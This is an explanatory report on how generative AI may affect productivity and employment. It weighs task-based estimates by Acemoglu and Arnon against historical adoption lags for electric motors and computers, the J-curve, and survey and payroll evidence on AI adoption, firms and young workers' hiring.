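gain in productivity ≈ share of total costs spent on tasks that use AI × average cost saving on those tasks

Productivity here means total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from its labour and capital combined. The rule follows from Hulten's theorem, a standard result in economics. It is most accurate for small changes, because when a task becomes much cheaper, people buy more of what it produces and the cost shares change.

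### Acemoglu's calculation

The MIT economist Daron Acemoglu applied the rule to AI in a paper first circulated in April 2024 and later published as *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (Acemoglu, 2025). The draft's abstract, which appears in Marginal Revolution's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), puts the gain at no more than 0.71 percent over ten years, or about 0.07 percentage points a year. The arithmetic has three steps:

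20% of GDP exposed to AI × 23% of that worth automating = 4.6% of GDP

27% saving on labour × labour's 57% share of costs = 15.4% saving on total costs

4.6% × 15.4% = 0.71%

The 27 percent is the average of two early results. In one study, customer service staff with an AI assistant completed 14 percent more work, and in the other, professionals wrote 40 percent faster with ChatGPT. The 23 percent comes from a study of computer vision, software that interprets images, and nobody has shown that the figure applies to language models.

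Both inputs are disputable, so it helps to change them one at a time. The table's 40 percent figures for exposure and labour savings come from the Penn Wharton projection described below. The assumption that half of exposed tasks are worth automating is only illustrative.

| Change to Acemoglu's inputs | Tasks affected (% of GDP) | Saving on total costs (%) | Productivity gain (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
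| None | 4.6 | 15.4 | 0.7 |
| 40% of GDP exposed, up from 20% | 9.2 | 15.4 | 1.4 |
| 50% of exposed tasks worth automating, up from 23% | 10.0 | 15.4 | 1.5 |
| 40% saving on labour, up from 27% | 4.6 | 22.8 | 1.0 |
| All three changes | 20.0 | 22.8 | 4.6 |

No single change raises the gain much above 1.5 percent, but the inputs multiply, so making all three changes raises it more than sixfold. People who agree on the rule can therefore still expect very different effects from AI.

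Acemoglu thought even 0.71 percent might be too high, because the early evidence came from tasks that are easy to learn and in which success is easy to recognise. In harder tasks, the right decision depends on context, and there may be no objective measure of success for a model to learn from. But the early evidence also came from models far weaker than today's, such as the GPT-3.5 used in the writing experiment. Savings on the same tasks could be larger today, and more tasks could be worth automating.

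### Adding a timetable for adoption

Acemoglu's method gives the total gain over a period but not how the gain changes from year to year. Arnon projects those changes in *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth*, written for the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania. The projection multiplies the long-run gain by an adoption rate that rises over time.

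Arnon also finds that 40 percent of GDP is exposed to AI, twice Acemoglu's 20 percent, which doubles the expected effect of AI on the economy. Both estimates use ratings by Eloundou and colleagues, which sort tasks into five classes by how much of each task AI could do. Acemoglu counted only the tasks of which AI could do at least 90 percent, while Arnon also counts those of which it could do between 50 and 90 percent. Arnon argues that Acemoglu left this class out because he misread its score of 0.5 as meaning that AI could do half the work.

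Like Acemoglu, Arnon assumes that 23 percent of exposed tasks are worth automating. These tasks account for just under 10 percent of GDP at first and around 15 percent after two decades, while the saving on labour rises from 25 to 40 percent. If labour makes up 57 percent of costs, which is Acemoglu's figure, the starting values would give a long-run gain of about 1.3 percent and the later values about 3.4 percent.

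Arnon based the timetable on how PCs, the internet, smartphones and cloud computing spread through workplaces. Each typically reached 40 to 50 percent of workers within a decade of its introduction, and its spread then slowed sharply. Early survey data suggested that generative AI was spreading somewhat faster. Arnon projected that AI would add 0.01 percentage points to productivity growth in 2025, 0.09 in 2027 and 0.18 in 2030, with a peak of about 0.2 in 2032. Productivity would be 1.5 percent higher than without AI by 2035, nearly 3 percent by 2055 and 3.7 percent by 2075.

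The weak point in this calculation is the measure of adoption. The formula needs the share of *profitable tasks*, weighted by cost, for which firms have started using AI, but the historical figures mostly count people who used a technology at work at all. By that count, generative AI had reached 45 percent of American workers by May 2026. Putting 45 percent into the formula would imply that nearly half the long-run gain had already arrived, which is very unlikely when most users rely on AI for only a small part of their work. Arnon's figure for 2025 is tiny for the same reason, since most businesses had yet to deploy the tools and gain experience with them.

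### What the task formula leaves out

Both calculations estimate how much AI lowers the cost of work that people already do. Arnon lists three things this leaves out: changes in product quality, new products and tasks, and effects on innovation. The formula works well for a company that uses AI to answer the same customer emails at lower cost, but not for one that uses it to offer every customer a personal tutor. Nobody could afford to provide that before, so there was no earlier cost to reduce.

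Innovation could matter most, because it can change the rate of growth as well as the level of output. If AI sped up research enough to raise annual productivity growth by 0.1 percentage points, productivity would be about 1 percent higher after ten years, which is more than Acemoglu's total. After thirty years it would be about 3 percent higher, and the gain would still be growing. In Arnon's projection, by contrast, growth returns almost to its old rate once adoption levels off. Arnon notes that the effects on innovation and quality could also be negative, for instance if firms replaced good service with cheap service.

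The formula also leaves out gains from reorganising work. It adds up the savings on each existing task, but some of the largest gains from earlier technologies came from changing which tasks people did and in what order.

### Electric motors in old factories

The economic historian Paul David made this argument in 1990 by comparing computers with the electric dynamo. Factories probably first used electricity to drive machinery in 1883, according to *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983). Until then, a steam engine or water wheel turned long steel shafts that hung from the ceiling, and leather belts carried the motion to each machine. The shafts turned all day, even when few machines were running. Machines had to stand in rows beside the shafts, and a single breakdown could stop a whole room.

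Owners of the first electric factories replaced the steam engine with a large motor and left the shafts and belts where they were. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, one motor drove 1,200 looms. The mill could now draw power from a dam some distance upriver, but the work inside went on as before.

In the 1890s some engineers began to divide machines into groups, each with its own motor and a shorter shaft. The bigger change was "unit drive", which gave every machine its own motor. As David and Wright (1999) explain in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, factories could then place machines in the order in which materials moved through them. Buildings could have one storey and lighter walls, because they no longer had to support the shafts. Managers could also rearrange one department without shutting down the others.

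The table shows the spread of electric motors alongside Devine's productivity figures for American manufacturing. The shares for 1889 and 1899 come from David (2000), *Understanding Digital Technology’s Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth*, and the later shares come from David and Wright.

| Year | Electric motors' share of factory power (%) | Output per hour worked (1879 = 100) | Output per unit of capital (1879 = 100) |
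|---|---|---|---|
| 1889 | under 0.5 | 126.8 | 77.5 |
| 1899 | about 5 | 146.2 | 69.9 |
| 1919 | just over 50 | 186.6 | 48.9 |
| 1929 | nearly 80 | 321.5 | 74.5 |

Between 1899 and 1919, electric motors grew from about 5 percent of factory power to more than half, while output per hour rose by 28 percent. Over the next ten years, output per hour rose by 72 percent. Output per unit of capital, which had been falling for decades, recovered in the 1920s.

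Owners had good reasons to wait. It was rarely profitable to knock down a working factory just to rearrange the machines, and electricity from regional power companies became much cheaper only after about 1914. The investment boom of the 1920s then paid for new buildings. Some older plants still used an electric motor to turn their shafts in the 1960s.

Electricity was only one cause of the boom. Mass immigration from Europe ended with the First World War and the laws that followed it, and by the early 1920s hourly wages in industry were 50 to 70 percent higher, relative to prices, than a decade before. This gave employers more reason to use labour carefully and keep experienced workers. David and Wright credit the combination of electrification and these changes in the labour market. As evidence for a common technological cause, they point out that productivity growth sped up in 13 of 14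 major industry groups, and that industries which electrified more also got more output from their capital. But these comparisons cover whole industries. *Gains from factory electrification* (2025) notes that few data on individual factories remain because census records were destroyed, so it is hard to tell how much any one factory gained from electricity.

### Solow's remark about computers

In 1987 the economist Robert Solow wrote, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." The figures in David's paper support his remark. Output per hour in American business grew by about 3.1 percent a year between 1950 and 1972, 1.3 percent between 1972 and 1988, and 0.8 percent between 1988 and 1996, when PCs were spreading through offices.

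One explanation is that computers were still too small a part of the economy to raise growth much. The economist Daniel Sichel estimated that from 1987 to 1993, the amount of computer hardware in use grew by about 17 percent a year and software by 15 percent. But hardware accounted for only 0.9 percent of national income and software for 0.7 percent, so together they added about 0.26 percentage points to annual growth. Acemoglu's calculation likewise multiplies a large improvement by a small share. David accepts that the share was small but objects that this cannot explain why the rest of productivity growth collapsed.

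David argues that computers, like motors, needed a long period of adjustment. Companies gave PCs to individual employees without changing how the employees worked together. Writing a business letter came to involve company templates, file servers, backups and calls to technical support, which could use up the time the computer saved. The statistics also missed some benefits. A telephone line that took airline bookings around the clock was useful to travellers but did not count as extra output.

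Productivity growth eventually picked up. In January 2000, David dated the change to 1997 and thought it was too early to say whether it would last. Economists now usually date it from 1995, and it faded after about 2004. The boom fits David's account but isn't clean evidence for it, because part of the increase came from rapid improvement in making computers and chips, which did not require offices to reorganise.

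### The productivity J-curve

The economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson argue that the adjustment period also distorts productivity statistics. A general-purpose technology needs complementary investment in training, data, software and reorganisation before it pays off. National accounts record much of the cost of that investment but little of what it creates. According to Chicago Booth's *Why Hasn’t Technology Sped Up Productivity?*, statistics therefore understate productivity growth at first and overstate it later. On a chart, measured productivity dips and then climbs, forming a J shape.

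A hypothetical firm has 100 employees who make 100 units of goods a year. For four years, ten of them stop making goods and instead clean up old records, retrain colleagues and design new procedures for AI. The firm now sells 90 units a year with the same 100 employees, so its measured productivity is 10 percent lower. The staff are as productive as before, but the measure leaves out the 10 units' worth of better records and procedures they also produce.

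After four years the firm has built up 40 units' worth of this hidden capital, and all 100 employees return to making goods. Output rises to 115 units. If the hidden capital earns an ordinary return of 15 percent a year, 6 of the 15 extra units are a return on that investment, much as they would be if the firm had bought a machine. Measured productivity therefore rises by 15 percent, although the true increase is 9 percent.

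The J-curve makes weak productivity figures hard to interpret. They could mean that firms are investing heavily in changes that will raise productivity later, or that AI isn't having much effect. Anyone can defend a disappointing technology by appealing to hidden investment, so the argument needs evidence that the investment is taking place.

### Evidence from American manufacturers

In *The Rise of Industrial AI in America*, McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2025) looked for a J-curve inside firms. Brynjolfsson is one of the four researchers, so this is not an independent test of the theory. They studied manufacturers' use of AI before generative AI became common. These uses included machine vision for quality control, sales forecasting and automated vehicles that move materials. About 23 percent of plants used some form of AI in 2021.

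The researchers' main source is a mandatory 2021 Census Bureau survey of plants, which had a 68 percent response rate. A second dataset follows about 55,000 manufacturing firms from 2012 to 2017, and they then tracked those firms' growth to 2021. They combined each plant's answers into an index of AI use and measured differences in standard deviations, a unit based on how much plants typically vary.

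| Comparison | Period | Result for one standard deviation more AI use |
|---|---|---|
| Similar plants | 2021 | Total factor productivity 1.3% lower |
| Plants whose AI use depended on having the expertise | 2021 | Total factor productivity 44% lower |
| The same firms over time | 2012–2017 | Productivity about 2% lower |
| Younger plants | 2017–2021 | Growth in output per worker about 2% higher |
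| Firms of all ages | 2017–2021 | Employment up 0.8%, while the sector's fell 1.5% |

The 44 percent estimate needs the most caution. Well-run plants may be more likely to adopt AI, which would make AI look better than it is. To get around this, the researchers used plant managers' answers about barriers to AI. Plants whose managers did not mention a lack of AI expertise used about 8 percent more AI, and the researchers assumed this difference had nothing to do with how well the plants were run. They then scaled the small difference in AI use up to a whole standard deviation, which also magnifies any flaw in the comparison.

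The estimate applies only to the roughly 3 percent of plants in the sample that adopted AI because they happened to have the skills. These plants were much less digitised than average, so they may have lacked the data that AI needs. McElheran and colleagues do not consider such a large loss typical. The losses of 1 to 2 percent are a better guide to the average manufacturer, and the comparison of the same firms over time also has the advantage of ending before the pandemic disrupted factories.

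McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Adoption of Industrial AI in America*, found that a plant's earlier productivity did not predict whether it used AI. This is evidence against the possibility that plants turned to AI because they were already struggling.

Other changes at the plants suggest that the productivity losses were real and not only a result of uncounted investment. Plants that used more AI had more half-finished goods waiting between steps, bought more industrial robots and cut staff. The losses were largest at plants at least 25 years old, which, like the owners of old steam-powered factories, had more to lose by changing. Many of these plants dropped established routines, such as reviewing production figures with front-line workers, and this accounts for roughly half of their loss.

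The later recovery is less certain than the early dip. The growth figures cover only firms that survived to 2021, so they leave out any that AI helped put out of business. The data don't show the exact year each firm adopted AI, and they end in 2022, so they can't show when the gains began to outweigh the losses. Industrial AI also changes physical production, whereas giving staff a chatbot risks much less disruption and may bring smaller gains later.

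### Could the lag be shorter this time?

Electric power took decades to raise output, partly because factories had to wait for power stations and new buildings. Firms don't have to build either to use AI. When a developer releases a better model, customers can switch to it the same day, and the OpenRouter data on Anthropic's models show that paying users soon do. Some gains also come without any reorganisation. One study that Arnon reviews found that software developers completed 26 percent more tasks with an AI coding assistant.

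AI may also be able to do part of the reorganising. It can write the code that connects a customer database to an accounting system, convert old records into a usable format, and draft procedures and training materials. Electric motors could not help engineers redesign factories in this way. AI could therefore reduce both the cost of complementary investment and the time it takes.

Past technologies give some reason to expect a shorter lag. Electric motors supplied about 5 percent of factory power in 1899, twenty years before manufacturing productivity began to grow quickly. Computers provided 4.9 percent of the services American businesses got from their equipment in 1985, ten years before the productivity rise of 1995. The second delay was about half as long as the first, but the two percentages measure different things, and two cases are too few to establish a trend.

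New firms could shorten the lag further, because they have no old routines to replace. In the manufacturing study, young firms fared better than old ones after adopting AI. If young firms take customers from older competitors, an industry can reorganise even when most of its established firms don't. But start-ups still take years to grow large enough to affect national output.

The case for a long lag is that most American firms using AI had, by early 2026, changed nothing in their business to accommodate it. The average user's reported time savings have also hardly grown since late 2024, although the models have improved a great deal. "AI isn't plug-and-play," Kristina McElheran says in MIT Sloan's *The ‘productivity paradox’ of AI adoption in manufacturing firms*. Much of the remaining work is getting people to agree, changing contracts, satisfying regulators and deciding who is responsible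 for mistakes, and faster software doesn't obviously speed up any of these.

Frequent updates can slow firms down. David argued that the steady stream of new PC software in the 1990s kept workers relearning their tools and made it hard to settle into efficient routines. An insurer that lets AI pay claims faces a similar problem, because it has to retest the system whenever its model changes.

The case for a short lag has strong evidence that AI reaches people quickly and brings gains in particular tasks. The claim that AI also speeds up reorganisation is plausible, but so far it has been inferred from what AI can do rather than measured in firms. The evidence for a long lag comes from real organisations but is becoming dated. The manufacturing data predate generative AI, and the Census figures on changes to businesses end in February 2026, before many firms had much experience with agents.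 Statistical agencies could help settle the question by asking firms when they first used AI regularly and when they first redesigned a process around it. If the time between the two is shorter for firms that started using AI in 2026 than for those that started in 2023, the lag is shrinking.

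## Which measures track changes in productivity and employment

Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026), in *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, describe the usual order of events for a general-purpose technology. The technology improves and gets cheaper, then firms invest in it and adopt it, and national productivity and employment change only later. If AI follows this order, measures of investment and adoption could in principle give governments early warning of its economic effects.

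### What a good predictor would have to do

A useful measure has to change before the outcome does. Makridis, Highfill and Samuels found in *AI Utilization and Economic Performance* that output after 2020 grew faster in the industries and states where more workers said they often used AI. But the workers were surveyed in 2025 and early 2026, and the output figures end in 2024, so the AI use measured in the survey cannot have caused that growth. The industries and states that used AI most in 2025 may also have used it most in earlier years, or industries that were already growing may have had more money to spend on it. The researchers describe their estimates as retrospective and not causal.

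The relationship should also hold in more than one setting. Interest rates, remote work and the recovery from the pandemic all affected some industries more than others after 2021, so some of their effects will correlate with AI use by chance. A pattern that appears in both American and European industries is less likely to be a coincidence.

The hardest objection to answer is that productive firms adopt AI first. Suppose AI has no effect on productivity. Half of a country's 1,000 firms produce $120,000 per worker and the other half produce $80,000. Sixty percent of the more productive firms use AI, but only 30 percent of the others do. Firms that use AI then average about $107,000 per worker, 13 percent more than the $95,000 average for firms that don't, even though AI caused none of the difference.

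Comparing growth instead of levels removes the effect of any lasting difference between firms. But if a new manager buys AI and fixes the company's other problems in the same year, the comparison can't separate the effect of AI from the effect of the other fixes.

### What executives report

Between November 2025 and January 2026, Yotzov and colleagues surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives, mostly chief executives and finance chiefs, in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. They asked each of them about AI adoption, its past effects and its expected effects. Of the firms surveyed, 69 percent used AI, most commonly to generate text, followed by creating images and other visual content and processing data. More than two thirds of the executives used AI themselves in a typical week, for an average of 1.5 hours.

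More than 90 percent of the executives said AI had not changed employment at their firm over the previous three years, and 89 percent said it had not changed sales per employee. Even if every firm that reported an effect on productivity used AI, about 84 percent of the firms using AI still reported none. A firm's adoption of AI was therefore a poor indicator of whether its executives had noticed a gain.

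Executives who reported no effect may have missed small gains. Sales per employee rise and fall with prices, orders and staff turnover, so an improvement of 1 percent would be hard to notice. In such a survey, "no effect" means no effect large enough for an executive to notice and attribute to AI.

The same executives expected larger effects over the next three years. On average, they predicted that AI would raise productivity at their firms by 1.4 percent and output by 0.8 percent, and cut employment by 0.7 percent. These forecasts are consistent, since a firm that makes 0.8 percent more with 0.7 percent fewer people raises output per worker by about 1.5 percent. The job losses would total about 1.75 million across the four countries by 2028. American executives expected a larger productivity gain of 2.25 percent. American employees, by contrast with the executives, expected AI to raise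 employment at their firms by 0.5 percent.

Executives know their own hiring plans better than anyone, so there is good reason to take their employment forecast seriously. They are less well placed to judge how well AI will work, and their forecast of 1.4 percent isn't based on experience, because nearly all of them had seen no effect from AI yet. Researchers won't be able to check it until around the end of 2028.

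The survey also found that larger, more productive and higher-paying firms were more likely to use AI. Anyone who simply compared users with non-users would therefore credit AI with advantages that many of these firms probably had before they adopted it.

### AI and jobs in the Census survey

The Census Bureau has twice asked firms how AI affected their total employment in the previous six months. Around the end of 2025, 2.3 percent of AI-using firms said AI had increased employment, 2.0 percent said it had decreased it and 95.7 percent reported no change, according to Tabarrok. Two years earlier the figures were 2.8, 2.6 and 94.6 percent. Weighting firms by their number of employees gives much the same result. In every sector except information, at least 92 percent reported no change.

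Between the two surveys, the share of firms using AI rose from about 5 percent to 18 percent, while the share of those users reporting an effect on jobs fell slightly. As a result, the share of all firms reporting any effect on jobs rose from about 3 in 1,000 to about 8 in 1,000. Part of this increase comes from the Bureau's wider question about AI use.

Among firms using AI, five times as many said it had taken over an employee's task as said it had reduced employment. Most firms that hand tasks to AI evidently keep the people who did them, at least at first. The St. Louis Fed's *New Survey Findings on AI Adoption and Its Effects on Employment* reports a similar pattern among businesses in its part of the Midwest and South. They were mainly using AI to produce more with their existing staff. Most expected little or no change in staffing over the next year, though many expected to need different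 skills.

Total employment can change even when equal shares of firms gain and lose staff. If one company cuts 500 jobs and 50 small firms each add one, 50 times as many firms report an increase as a decrease, but total employment falls by 450. A firm that cancels three planned hires has as many staff as before, so its manager may well answer "no change". The question also misses job losses at a firm without AI that loses customers to a competitor that uses it.

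### Danish workers' pay and hours

Official records can show effects that managers overlook. For their 2025 paper *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, the economists Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 Danish workers in late 2023 and late 2024 and linked their answers to government data on pay and hours. The workers were in 11 occupations that seemed especially open to AI, including software development, journalism, teaching and customer support.

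Humlum and Vestergaard compared changes in pay and hours between workers who used chatbots and those who did not. They also used differences in employers' policies, since workers whose employers encouraged chatbots were more likely to use them. Both comparisons partly address the objection that the best workers adopt first. Chatbots had no significant effect on earnings or recorded hours in any of the 11 occupations, and the estimates ruled out average effects larger than 1 percent.

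The users reported saving about 3 percent of their working time. The study could have detected a proportional rise in their pay but did not find one. The savings could have gone to employers as extra output, to customers as better service, or to the workers as a slightly easier day.

The data behind this result cover only the chatbots of 2023 and 2024, before agents were common. Comparing workers who already have jobs is also a poor way to detect reduced hiring, which is the problem found in the American evidence on young workers.

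### Adoption and growth by industry

Comparisons between industries give more support to adoption rates as a predictor of productivity growth. In *Mind the Gap*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) found that industries with higher AI adoption had faster productivity growth in recent years, though they don't claim that AI caused it. The relationship was statistically significant and of similar size in Europe and the United States. They found no clear relationship between adoption and employment.

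Whether AI adoption tracks output can depend on how adoption is measured. Makridis and colleagues found a link when they measured how often workers used AI, but not when they used firms' answers to the BTOS. One possible reason is that frequent use by workers affects output more directly than whether a firm reports using AI. But the worker measure varied by both state and industry, while the BTOS measure varied only by industry, which gave the researchers much less to compare. The result therefore supports using detailed data at least as much as it supports surveying workers.

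In *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA's Industry Economic Accounts*, Highfill and Samuels (2026) grouped American industries by how many of their firms used AI and compared their growth before and after the end of 2021. After that date, productivity grew faster in the AI-intensive industries than in the others, and the AI-intensive industries used fewer inputs. The results were weaker under different assumptions about when AI became widespread, but they still suggested that AI saved labour.

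AI adoption at the time was probably too low to explain the main result. Only 5.2 percent of firms used AI in 2022, including those that had only tested it, and an adoption rate of about 7 percent was enough to put an industry in the top quarter. If the adopting firms in such an industry were of average size, AI would have had to make them about 14 percent more productive to raise the industry's productivity by 1 percent. The top quarter also included information, professional services and company headquarters, which differ from mining and construction in many ways besides AI use.

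*Early Evidence on the Relationship Between AI, Costs, and Prices*, a companion study by Highfill and Samuels, found that AI-intensive industries charged lower prices, partly because they spent less on labour and materials. Real efficiency gains would produce this pattern, but here too, other differences between these industries and the rest might explain it.

### Hours saved and productivity growth

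Time savings should predict productivity better than adoption does, because adoption also counts people who use AI without getting much from it. In *The State of Generative AI Adoption in 2025*, Bick, Blandin and Deming (2025) tested this by comparing the hours workers in each industry said AI saved them with the industry's productivity growth. They measured growth against each industry's pre-pandemic trend, so growth that only continued the trend did not count.

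Industries whose workers saved one percentage point more of their hours by using AI had productivity growth that was, on average, 2.7 points further above trend, according to SmartBrief's *AI productivity is finally hitting the real economy*. The correlation was 0.32, so time savings accounted for only about 10 percent of the differences between industries. In a sample of 20 industries, chance would produce a correlation at least that far from zero about one time in six. Bick and colleagues stress that the relationship isn't evidence of cause, because many things affect productivity, but they consider it a sign that AI may already be having a noticeable effect.

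Time savings alone can't explain a figure as large as 2.7. A team that saves one hour in every hundred and spends it on equally productive work produces about 1 percent more, which leaves 1.7 points unexplained. AI may also improve the quality of work or complete jobs with nobody present, and workers wouldn't report either as time saved. Or industries that were speeding up for other reasons may also have adopted AI more eagerly.

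American output per hour grew by 1.43 percent a year from 2015 to 2019 and by 2.16 percent a year from late 2022 to mid-2025. By the end of that period, it was 1.89 percentage points above the earlier trend. In mid-2025, workers reported that AI saved them 1.81 percent of all work hours. The two figures are close, but AI would explain the whole gap only if workers turned every saved hour into output and nothing else had changed since before the pandemic.

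Luck calculates in *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* that slower growth in labour inputs can account for the entire measured pickup in total factor productivity, so there may be no technology boom to explain. Growth in capital inputs also slowed, which is hard to reconcile with heavy investment in AI unless the statistics miss much of that investment. The J-curve theory predicts this kind of omission, so the evidence weakens the case for a boom but does not rule one out.

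Hours saved are therefore a promising measure, but only one weak test supports them. The RPS collects this data every quarter, so Bick and colleagues could repeat the comparison using time savings from one year and productivity growth from the next. The possible cause would then at least come before the effect.

### How well exposure scores predict AI use

Many studies of jobs rank occupations by exposure to AI, then check whether employment has fallen in the highest-ranked ones. They don't use data on adoption or hours saved. Exposure scores are convenient because they exist for every occupation and don't change when people adopt AI, but the method works only if the scores identify the jobs that AI is affecting.

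In their study of tasks, Bick and colleagues compared scores with the share of workers in each occupation who use generative AI. The scores explain 5 to 53 percent of the variation in their summary, but a sixth score in their charts explains less than 5 percent.

| How the score rates an occupation | Variation in adoption between occupations explained (%) |
|---|---|
| Overlap between the abilities it requires and those AI has shown | 53 |
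| Tasks a language model could speed up, generous assumptions | 50 |
| Tasks a language model could speed up, middle assumptions | 40 |
| Overlap between its tasks and patented inventions | 23 |
| Tasks a language model could speed up, cautious assumptions | 5 |
| Suitability of its tasks for machine learning, as judged in 2018 | under 1 |

The scores are much worse at predicting which workers within an occupation use AI. Even a worker's exact occupation explains less than 18 percent of the variation in whether individuals use AI, and two of the best scores explain 8 to 9 percent.

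Errors in exposure scores can hide a real effect. Suppose AI cuts entry-level jobs by 20 percent in firms that rely on it heavily and has no effect elsewhere. If those firms provide 60 percent of entry-level jobs in high-exposure occupations and 20 percent in low-exposure ones, entry-level employment falls by 12 percent in the first group and 4 percent in the second. A study comparing the two groups would find a gap of 8 points, less than half the 20 percent cut at the firms that rely heavily on AI.

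Comparing occupations by exposure score can also show an AI effect where none exists, because highly exposed occupations have other things in common. Suppose 70 percent of workers in the high-exposure group are graduates, compared with 10 percent in the low-exposure group. If employers cut graduate jobs by a tenth for reasons unrelated to AI, employment falls by 6 percentage points more in the high-exposure group.

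An exposure score that overestimates adoption could still be right about job losses. Bick and colleagues found that 30 percent of customer service representatives use AI, while one score predicts 61 percent. But if a company replaces its call centre with a chatbot, it has no representatives left to survey. Adoption surveys show where AI helps people who still have jobs, and a good exposure score might also capture work that AI takes over completely.

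### The employment gap for young workers

The best-known study of this kind, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), uses payroll records from the company ADP. The sample contains between 3.5 and 5 million employees a month at firms that stayed in the data from January 2021 to June 2026. The researchers sorted occupations into fifths by exposure, using the score from the table above that uses middle assumptions.

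Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed fifths and grew by about 10 percent in the other three. For every 100 young workers at the start, the exposed group had about 89 at the end, compared with about 110 if it had grown as fast as the other group. This 19 percent shortfall is the study's headline figure, up from 15 percent a year earlier.

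The 19 percent is a gap between two groups of young workers, and experienced workers showed no comparable gap. Total employment of 22- to 25-year-olds at these firms fell by only 1.9 percent, because growth in less exposed jobs offset most of the losses. Employment across all ages rose by about 6 percent, and by about 4 percent in the most exposed fifth of occupations.

Firms created the gap by hiring fewer young people into exposed jobs rather than by dismissing more of them, and separation rates fell in both groups. This helps reconcile the study with the Census answers, since a firm that stops replacing junior staff who leave may not think AI has reduced its employment.

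Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested several other explanations. The table compares employment growth among 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed fifth of occupations with growth in the least exposed fifth, so its figures differ a little from the 19 percent. The first five rows use firms that were in the payroll data from 2018.

| Data and adjustment | Period | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
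| Payroll data, no adjustment | November 2022 – June 2026 | −18 |
| Adjusted for sensitivity to interest rates | November 2022 – June 2026 | −18 |
| Adjusted for remote work | November 2022 – June 2026 | −15 |
| Adjusted for share of graduates | November 2022 – June 2026 | −9 |
| Adjusted for all three | November 2022 – June 2026 | −8 (could be chance) |
| Payroll data, no adjustment | 2022–2024 | −13 |
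| National household survey | 2022–2024 | −2 (could be chance) |

Adjusting for education halves the gap. The smaller figure is better if employers have become less willing to hire graduates for reasons other than AI, such as the pandemic's damage to their schooling. But if AI is good at the formal knowledge that people learn at college, the adjustment removes part of the effect the study is meant to measure. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reasonably treat the two figures as a range.

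The comparison with the national survey is a more serious problem for applying the result to the whole country. In professional, information and financial services, the gap is 23 points in the payroll data and 21 in the survey. The two sources differ most in education, health and public administration. Changes to the survey's population weights may explain some of the difference, but without the weights the national gap is still only 5 points. ADP's sample also overrepresents large firms, and young people turned away by these firms may have found work at smaller ones.

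The timing only partly fits AI as the cause. Exposed occupations did unusually well early in the pandemic, gaining 13 points on the least exposed by mid-2020, and then lost 30. The first 13 points of that decline reversed the earlier gain. The other 17 came after November 2022 and could be due to AI, remote work or lasting effects of the pandemic on education. SIEPR, Stanford University's institute for economic policy research, cites other studies that found similar effects on the hiring of young people in the United States and Britain, beginning in 2022. ChatGPT was released on November 30 of that year, so AI cannot easily explain any decline already under way before then.

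One of the study's robustness checks also weakens the link to AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues repeated the analysis with five other exposure scores, and employment of young workers in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell by 10 to 13 percent with each. They take this as a sign that the result is robust. But one of the five is the 2018 machine-learning score, which explains less than 1 percent of the variation in generative AI use. Since a score almost unrelated to AI use gives a similar decline, the cause may be something that white-collar jobs share, whether or not people in them use AI.

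Two other findings are more consistent with AI as the cause. The decline was steepest in occupations where people mostly hand whole tasks to Claude, with no similar decline where they mostly work with it. This result depends on Claude's chat logs, which Bick and colleagues criticise for assigning tasks to the wrong occupations. The study also grouped American states by how much their residents use Claude. Employment of young people in the most exposed jobs fell by about 19 percent in the states with the heaviest use, and it fell least in the states with the lightest use. The heaviest-use states may have had larger technology industries to begin with, but this comparison is at least based on use.

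Evidence from other countries is mixed. In October 2026 the Banque de France reported that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in AI-exposed occupations since late 2022, with no discernible fall in total headcount, a pattern close to the American one. In November 2026 Head Topics covered a Statistics Canada study that found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring. Youth hiring in Canada also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI, which suggests a weak market for young workers in general. Both findings could be true if AI is adding to a slump that began for other reasons.

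AI has probably reduced entry-level hiring in some exposed occupations, but the evidence doesn't support attributing the whole 19 percent to it. Linking each firm's AI use to its hiring would be a better test. Brynjolfsson and colleagues couldn't do this because ADP removes firm names from the data. They point out that such studies must account for differences between firms that adopt AI and those that don't.

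### Gaps between workers and between firms

If AI is widening inequality among workers, it appears to be doing so more through hiring than through pay. In the ADP data, base pay followed similar paths in more and less exposed jobs, though this excludes bonuses and shares, which matter most in highly paid occupations. The Danish study also found no difference in earnings between chatbot users and others.

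Women work in more exposed occupations than men at every age, and in the ADP data employment fell more steeply for young women than for young men. By contrast, Highfill and Samuels's industry study found that employment in AI-intensive industries shifted towards younger and less educated workers. The results may differ because the study's data end in 2023, when the gap for young workers in exposed occupations was still growing, and because an industry can hire more young people overall while hiring fewer for its most exposed jobs.

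Differences between firms could also grow. Executives at larger and higher-paying firms were more likely to use AI and more optimistic about its effect on productivity. If they are right, AI will widen these firms' existing lead. Few studies have followed adopters long enough to find out.

### Expected use as an early signal

Firms' plans to use AI could give more warning than their current use. Highfill and Samuels, in *AI Expectations and Outcomes*, compared firms' six-month forecasts of their AI use in the BTOS from 2023 onwards with their actual use. On average, the forecasts came within two percentage points of actual use, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Evaluating Predictions of AI Use and Actual Use*, though accuracy varied greatly between industries.

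An error of two points is large when few firms use AI. Under the Census Bureau's old question, the national rate of AI use rose by only about 1.6 points every six months, so always predicting no change would have been about as accurate.

Firms' forecasts of AI use have become more useful. In the third quarter of 2023, firms' answers implied that the share using AI would grow by more than 25 percent in six months, but it grew by only 14 percent, TechInformed reports. Adoption then exceeded forecasts for a while. Forecasts from the last quarter of 2025 were only about one percentage point too low, whereas a forecast of no change would have missed by almost four. Firms in finance and professional services, where AI use is common, still underestimated its growth.

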